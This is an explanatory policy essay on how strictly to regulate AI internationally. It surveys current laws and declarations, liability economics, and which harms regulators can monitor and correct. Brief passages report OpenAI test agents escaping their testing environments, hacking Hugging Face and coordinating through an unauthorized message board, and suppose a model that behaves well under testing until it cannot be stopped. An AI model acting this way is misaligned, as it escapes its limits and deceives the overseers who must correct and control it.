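# Light-touch or binding international regulation of AI: how strict to be when the risk of catastrophe is uncertain

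## The choice between light-touch and binding international rules

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, from voluntary standards to laws that forbid an activity. They have to choose among these while the technology is changing fast and experts disagree widely about how dangerous it will become. People already use AI to commit fraud and break into computer systems. Other harms, including human extinction, have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past records.

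In September 2026, company, UN and government leaders disagreed publicly about how strictly to control AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), UN human rights chief Volker Türk called self-regulation by the companies "nowhere near sufficient", both for existing harms and for autonomous models that get around human safeguards. A week later, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United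 States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not stifle its growth.

Much of this dispute is about how easily a regulator can monitor and reverse a harm. The harder that is, the stronger the case for adopting binding international rules now, before the evidence is complete, instead of light ones.

Suppose a real-estate developer uses an AI tool to screen out buyers of a particular race. The rejected buyers can complain, and a court can examine the records and order a remedy. Other developers will take note, and society will handle the next case better. Now suppose an AI system escapes its operators for good. People may never get a second case in which to apply what they learn. Recognizing this difference doesn't settle which example AI's main dangers resemble. A government could accept it and still reject a treaty, because it thinks all the serious harms are like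 the first example or that the second is too unlikely to justify a treaty.

### What the terms mean

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. European Union law calls roughly this category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Companies train and run such models on *compute*, meaning chips, data centers and electricity. Regulators are interested in compute because it is physical and an auditor can check how a company uses it, which is much harder to do with ideas or code.

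*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can still investigate and change course after an incident of that size, but they could not do so after a full loss of control.

*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Losing control of AI could lead to either outcome, as could an engineered pandemic. Many people who worry about existential risk are thinking of *superintelligence*, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. President Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name for the whole field (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*), so a White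 House document with "super intelligence" in its title might not be about superintelligence in the older sense.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. If a company releases a model that criminals then use to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the damage while the company keeps the revenue. Similarly, a government that lets its companies take risks gains jobs and tax revenue, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. The company-level problem is more prominent with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, which began as government projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) lists the much wider set of private actors as one reason older arms control models fit AI badly.

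### Three choices inside "strict or light"

Asking whether rules should be strict or light runs together three things that a government can decide separately.

Rules differ first in how much they restrict. *Light-touch regulation* leaves development free and relies on disclosure, monitoring, liability or voluntary standards. *Stringent regulation* can forbid, delay or cap an activity before any harm has occurred. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a rough scale for the many degrees in between. They put voluntary testing before release near the bottom and call export controls on chips a modest step. Licences for new models and limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download, come much higher. They rank an intervention higher the more it relies on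 anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law.

The second choice is whether the rule is *binding*, meaning legally obligatory for those it covers. The third is whether it is national or international. A binding international rule obliges the states that have accepted it, and they usually then have to pass their own laws to make companies comply.

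People tend to picture only the two corners of this space, a voluntary national code and a strict global treaty. The first certainly exists. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, boiled the terms down to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the less familiar combinations matter just as much:

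- **Strict, binding and national.** The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could order American companies to stop improving their frontier models for a time. No treaty would be necessary.
- **Light, binding and international.** Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The duty has legal force across the whole Union, yet a company that reports an incident may carry on developing.
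- **Binding, international and weak.** The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon, so on paper it is as strict as a treaty can be. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists it as having limited enforcement mechanisms. Legal obligation and actual compliance can come far apart.
- **Strict and voluntary.** Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities, a decision that the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) discusses. The company imposed that restriction on itself, and could have lifted it by itself.

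Separating the three choices also reveals a gap in the conditional claim. If a harm is irreversible, that is a reason to act before it happens, which supports a more restrictive rule, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be binding or international. The case for a binding rule needs a further premise, such as that companies will abandon their promises once a competitor pulls ahead. The case for an international rule depends on whether the danger crosses borders and whether one country's restraint would reduce it or merely shift the work elsewhere. I think of these as three separate arguments that are often made together, though any one can fail without the others.

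### Rules before harm and rules after it

Rules also differ in when they apply, and some apply before any harm occurs. A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts, and a mandatory test requires it to show a result first. In a *Statement* (2026) during the UN meetings, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, said he wants every country to demand proof that a system is safe and controllable before development and again before release. Certification is a milder version. Michael Frank's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (CSIS, 2023) proposed that staff who work on the most advanced AI could earn safety certificates, modelled on the standards for aerospace manufacturers and for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

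Other rules apply after harm occurs. Liability makes whoever caused the damage pay for it, a fine punishes a breach, and criminal law can send an executive to prison. Many of these rules need no new legislation. Frank reasons that if an algorithm hacks into a computer, its developer, the person who gave it instructions, or both would be liable under existing US law, and courts can work out which.

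Rules that make companies pay for harm after it happens can still prevent harm, because companies anticipate having to pay. If a company has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage and would have to pay for all of it, its expected bill is $500 million, and it has reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger. This works only if a court can trace the damage to the company and the company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. After human extinction, there would be no court to make anyone pay. The AI Futures Project concludes that risk assessments have to be forward-looking when a single failure is irreversible.

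Rules that apply before harm occurs require officials to act on predictions, and they burden harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask for a stronger justification when a rule is precautionary, particularly if a less restrictive alternative is available.

Rules that apply before any harm occurs are not always strict, though. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before launch under agreements with most of the frontier companies, according to the Washington Examiner. This testing is light-touch because the agreements are voluntary. A government can also combine such rules with ones that apply after harm. Aguirre, for example, proposes both licences and criminal liability for executives.

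### Four positions

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors light-touch rules. Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen society's defenses and gather evidence. The AI Futures Project wants US law to slow the leading companies, and the campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

Light-touch regulation covers a range of positions. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, wants legislation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* emphasizes existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, contracts and competition. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) favors a single federal baseline rather than fifty sets of state rules. The most hands-off position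 is the writer Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock describe in *Radical Optionality* as government enforcing existing law, helping industry regulate itself, and otherwise staying out.

Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose heavy restrictions on developers, but they ask much more of government. They want it to build resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. This includes screening orders for synthetic biological material and paying experts to find security flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats reducing uncertainty as a top policy goal in its own right.

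"Pacing" means controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. The AI Futures Project lists options ranging from a temporary pause to a legal cap on the risk a company may create. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, so the two disagree about the strictest option. Both would start with domestic rules and then seek coordination with other countries, above all China.

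Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for prohibiting its development. The full version of this demand is an international ban, but people can support international rules without supporting a ban. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Many kinds of agreement would fit what they call for.

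### The order of the decision

A government choosing between these positions has to answer several questions, and their order matters because the early answers make some of the later questions unnecessary.

1. What do the rules in force already require, and of whom? A new rule is worth its cost only where they leave a gap.
2. Which harms show early enough, and are traceable enough, for a regulator to correct them? Light rules can handle those. The remaining steps concern the rest.
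3. How likely is a catastrophe, given that experts disagree?
4. What would a strict rule cost in lost or delayed benefits, and how does that compare with the risk it removes?
5. Should the government act now or wait for better evidence? Waiting can have *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. So can a restriction, if it prevents something that nobody could undo.
6. What form should the rule take: a tax, a test period, a limit on risk or a pause?
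7. Would one country's rule be enough? If it wouldn't, governments need an agreement whose parties can check on each other.
8. Which events or test results should tighten the rule later, and which should loosen it?

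## What existing AI rules require and whom they bind

As of December 2026, the European Union and three US states have laws for the companies that build frontier models, although two of the state laws take effect in January. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. A European treaty on AI is open for signature but not yet in force, and two international declarations from the autumn of 2026 have no legal force.

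Most of these instruments require companies to disclose information. Only the EU's law lets a public authority take a frontier model off the market, and none requires a company to get permission before training one.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main duties and penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
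| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
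| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | Document the model; for the most capable ones, also test, reduce risks and report incidents; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI; no fines | Not in force |
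| White House accord | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Internal controls, audits and board oversight; no legal penalty | Signed September 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nobody | Asks for testing, common standards and work toward an international institution | Open for endorsement since September 21, 2026 |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody legally; states and companies signed | Common evaluation, incident sharing and shutdown mechanisms; no penalty | Signed November 9, 2026, and open to others |

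### The state laws

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

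California's SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is too much. But a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The law therefore makes some voluntary promises binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's law resembles California's but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The state has already opened registration for the developers the law covers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without an audit, officials depend heavily on what a company chooses to tell them.

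California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. It equals 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. A state penalty may still hurt a company's reputation, but it would hardly change the financial calculation for one that expected to earn billions by releasing a model early.

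### The federal position

The federal government has no comparable law, and the Trump administration wants to override the states' laws, but Congress has so far been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The White House asked Congress for such an act in March 2026, but the three state laws still stand.

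An override's effect on safety would depend on whether Congress replaced the state laws. It could enact equivalent federal duties, which would give companies one set of rules to follow instead of three. If it only struck the state laws down, the main American commitments left would be voluntary ones such as the September accord, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding". A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine.

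The US administration is willing to discuss AI with other governments but rejects international authority over it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on September 23 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents the same week, so the United States does not object to every agreement with other governments.

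### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI, and the past year's postponements mainly affect the rules on uses. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

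The dates for the general-purpose model duties did not change. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

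The Act sets no specific deadline for these incident reports. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, sets deadlines ranging from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in force to a binding international rule for frontier models. It applies in 27 countries, including to American and Chinese companies that offer models there. But its reach depends on how much developers want to be in the European market, because a developer that finds the duties too heavy can keep a model out of Europe and go on improving it elsewhere.

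### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, with a wider membership. In *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China.

Signing a treaty does not make a state a party to it. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification, by the EU on May 15. The treaty needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five. Because a waiting period of at least three months follows the last required ratification, the treaty could not enter into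 force before April 2027 even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention would then oblige its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI might harm them. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols, and much of its wording is loose. Under Article 16, parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but may conclude that none do. Each party oversees compliance at home and reports periodically to a conference of the parties. Any party can leave by giving notice, which takes effect three to four months later.

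The exemptions in Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, matter more for catastrophic risk:

- **National security and defense.** Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defense falls outside it completely. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one and notes that it covers every type of entity, so a private company working on national security could benefit from it. The text does attach a condition, that such work must respect international law and democratic institutions.
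- **Research before release.** The treaty does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** Each party has to address the risks that companies create, but it chooses how. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures".

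A state could therefore ratify the convention and comply with it fully while a military laboratory or a company on its territory trained a dangerous model. The convention is better suited to harms such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance, which it was mainly written to address.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched the Call for Control on September 21, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems over the summer. Some headlines made it sound stronger than it is. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said the leaders "seek" a UN-backed body to set safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, more carefully described a "possible" oversight body.

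*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office, contains three requests, each addressed to a different group.

The Call asks companies to develop their own safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It doesn't ask governments to require either by law, and it gives no consequence for a model that fails.

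The Call asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. A body with those powers could become the center of a strict regime. But exploring the idea does not commit states to creating one, and the text does not use the word "binding".

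Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of them signed for Finland. By the next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The launch signatories included Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan or India.

### The Paris Declaration

The second declaration came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on November 9. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its signatories, unlike those of the Call for Control, include companies, and some of its promises are specific.

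Developers' clearest commitment is to build mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, which much AI regulation does not. However, the text names no test result or level of risk at which developers must use these mechanisms. A developer also can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

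The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and agree to publish findings that are not sensitive. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decide that it isn't appropriate. Developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. What this requires depends on the country, and it requires nothing where no such standards exist.

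The language on incidents is weaker than the headline commitment to information sharing. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but nobody has to report a particular kind of incident by a particular date. Governments more firmly promise whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns.

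The list of signatories changed within a day. On November 9 the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list of November 10 added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI were on both lists. Only five of the countries that launched the Call for Control were on the Dutch list, and Germany, Spain and Singapore were among those missing.

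The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. No Chinese developer appears on either list. The declaration is therefore missing the two leading AI powers and several of the companies whose models would matter most.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits. The declaration imposes no fines and creates no inspectorate, and a company could keep every promise in it and still release a model that other signatories thought too dangerous. But the promises may help a government that wants to legislate later, because companies that have publicly agreed to build shutdown mechanisms will find it harder to argue that a law requiring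 them is unworkable.

### Which rules can stop a dangerous model

No instrument here requires developers to get approval before training a model. The closest are the EU's rules, which require a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The company may learn this before training ends. Notification gives officials time to ask questions, but the company can proceed without waiting for their response.

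Only the EU has a real power to intervene at the point of release. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. This power works mainly on models already on the market. Withdrawing a model would do a lot if people reach it through a company's servers, but very little if its weights are already on thousands of computers. Before release, the company itself judges whether it has reduced the risks enough. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

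The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The laws in New York, California and Illinois mainly require disclosure, though Illinois also requires audits. Officials may learn from a company's filings that a model is dangerous, but these laws don't give them the power to block its release.

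Rules about release would miss some dangers that arise during testing, because companies run many tests before they release anything. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorized message board. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Council of Europe convention has a similar exemption.

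SB 53 covers models in internal use, but even its reporting duty might not have applied to the Hugging Face case. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents' behavior met that description. If the company had decided it did not, California might have had no report to act on.

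## Testing whether a harm can be monitored and corrected

A *monitorable harm* is one that appears early enough, and that a regulator can trace well enough, to be corrected. Light-touch rules can usually handle such a harm. Five questions help determine whether an AI harm is monitorable and, if it isn't, what kind of rule it needs.

1. **Does it show early?** The warning has to come while there is still time to respond, so the answer depends partly on how fast the regulator is. An agency that already issues permits can suspend one within days. A legislature may take years and aim at the wrong target. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act never mentioned large language models, which had become the main regulatory concern by 2024.
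2. **Can someone trace it to a cause?** Regulators need to know what to change, and courts need to know whom to hold responsible. If people can see a harm but disagree about its cause, a government can still help the victims, but it may restrict the wrong activity.
3. **Can people reverse it?** Nobody can undo a death in a car crash, but a regulator can take the cars off the road and protect the next passenger. A harm is irreversible for a regulator's purposes if stopping the activity would no longer stop the damage.
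4. **Can those responsible pay for it?** If they can, the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful, and officials don't have to work out which precautions each company should take.
5. **Does it stay within one country?** A national regulator has little power over activities abroad, and little reason to count the damage that its own companies do to foreigners.

Harms that appear late or cannot be reversed call for rules that apply before they happen, and liability works badly for harms that are hard to trace or too large to pay for.

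### When liability fails

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out in the 1980s when liability controls risk better than safety regulation does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a company that spends an amount x on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the company to minimize the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

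x + p(x) · h

A company that faces only liability minimizes something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue after an accident, and y is the value of the company's assets. If victims sue, the company pays for the whole harm or hands over all its assets, whichever is less.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and victims would sue half the time. A $20 million safety measure would halve the risk, reducing the expected damage by $50 million, so society should want the company to adopt it. But an accident would cost the company only $1 billion on average, so it would be spending $20 million to save $5 million and has no financial reason to adopt the measure.

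Courts can fix part of this problem by raising damages. If victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the company's incentive (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). But doubling them achieves nothing in this example, because the company couldn't pay even the original $10 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties that can't fully pay what they owe "judgment proof". A government could require companies to hold more assets or buy insurance, but major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026).

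A safety standard applies whether or not the company is rich and whether or not anyone sues. But regulators usually know less about a company's risks than the company does. In the model in Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, they therefore have to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones. Liability alone is best in this model if victims always sue and companies can always pay, while regulation alone is best if lawsuits are rare enough or companies' assets small enough. Between these extremes, a government should use both. It can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed the standard. Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and regulating major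 hazards to health and the environment directly.

Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how large the possible harms are and how common each one is. Nobody knows this for new kinds of AI harm, and Bryan and Teodoridis think that such uncertainty favors liability. They would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. As a warning, they cite US nuclear regulators, who began accepting only "proven" reactor designs in the early 1960s and helped to lock the industry into a type that was not the most promising for either safety or efficiency. But they also cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports more caution when harms are irreversible and likely to occur in many places at once. In that case, a government may want to keep AI out of high-risk sectors, such as nuclear plants, until it has proved controllable elsewhere.

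### Six harms compared

**Driverless cars** do well on nearly every question. The robotaxi company Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles from two years ago may be weak evidence about today's cars.

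On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways until it could show that they handle such hazards safely. California had already imposed a restriction in May after similar incidents, and Sataua notes that Waymo's fixes had not stopped the incidents. Because each failure was small, the state's first correction could fail without serious harm. The order applied only in California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of them with no fix yet.

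**White-collar job losses** are visible in national statistics but hard to attribute to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research that found the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers trace the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and suggest AI only as a possible cause. Unlike someone who loses a job and can at least ask why, an applicant who never gets an offer usually can't tell whether AI played a part, and has nobody to sue.

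Economists who try to isolate AI's effect get different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most. Both could be right, since new graduates are a small part of the workforce. The jobs that new technologies create are also hard to identify in standard labor data, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* explains, so the losses may be easier to count than the gains. Still, a government can pay for retraining or unemployment benefits without knowing how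 much of the problem AI caused.

Undisclosed AI political ads are an ordinary, present-day harm that is partly irreversible. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, according to a count cited in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Investigators can often find out who paid for an ad, and the sponsor can afford a fine, but a fine three months later won't change who holds the seat if a fake video swings a close race.

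**AI-found software flaws** show how a correction can itself do damage. AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

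In November 2026, outages hit US banks, airlines, Microsoft services and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Everyone noticed immediately, but a week later the government still had no satisfying explanation, wrote Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*. Homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "SI", the president's new name for AI, was responsible, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. Bank executives and NSA officials told Congress more specifically that organizations were rushing to patch flaws before AI-equipped hackers could exploit them, and installed more patches at once than their systems could take, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit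 That Yes, It Was AI*. Waiting to patch is also dangerous. The FBI warned that attackers' AI tools move so fast that human defenders may not keep up, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026).

**AI-assisted biological weapons** may give some warning before an attack. An AI company could notice suspicious questions, or a DNA supplier could notice a suspicious order. But once someone has released a contagious pathogen, shutting down the AI model would not stop it from spreading. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and no company could pay for harm on that scale. Investigators might also fail to identify the attacker. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to publicly name the man it believed had sent them, who had already died.

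Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. The Hugging Face incident gave a clear warning, but a more capable model might detect when people are testing it and behave well until they can no longer stop it.

| Harm | Shows early? | Traceable? | Reversible? | Can those responsible pay? | Stays in one country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withdrawing the cars, though not for the dead | Usually | Yes |
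| White-collar job losses | Partly, in national statistics | Poorly | Mostly, but slowly | No clear payer, though governments can compensate | No, but each country can help its own workers |
| Undisclosed AI political ads | Sometimes | Often | Not after the vote | They can pay a fine, but can't restore a lost election | Mostly |
| AI-found software flaws | Sometimes, if defenders find them first | Often disputed | Usually, but rushed patches can cause outages | Often not in full | No |
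| AI-assisted biological weapons | Perhaps, before release | Often hard | No, if the pathogen spreads widely | No | No |
| Loss of control | Uncertain | Perhaps, if people keep some control | Only if it is partial | No, if it is large | No |

Sorting harms into "near-term" and "existential" would hide some of these differences. The harm from political ads is near-term, but nobody can reverse it after the vote. Both routes to catastrophe in the table could produce smaller incidents first. Those incidents help only if they come early enough and someone has the authority to act on them, so when to regulate depends on how likely a timely warning is.

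### Small harms that add up

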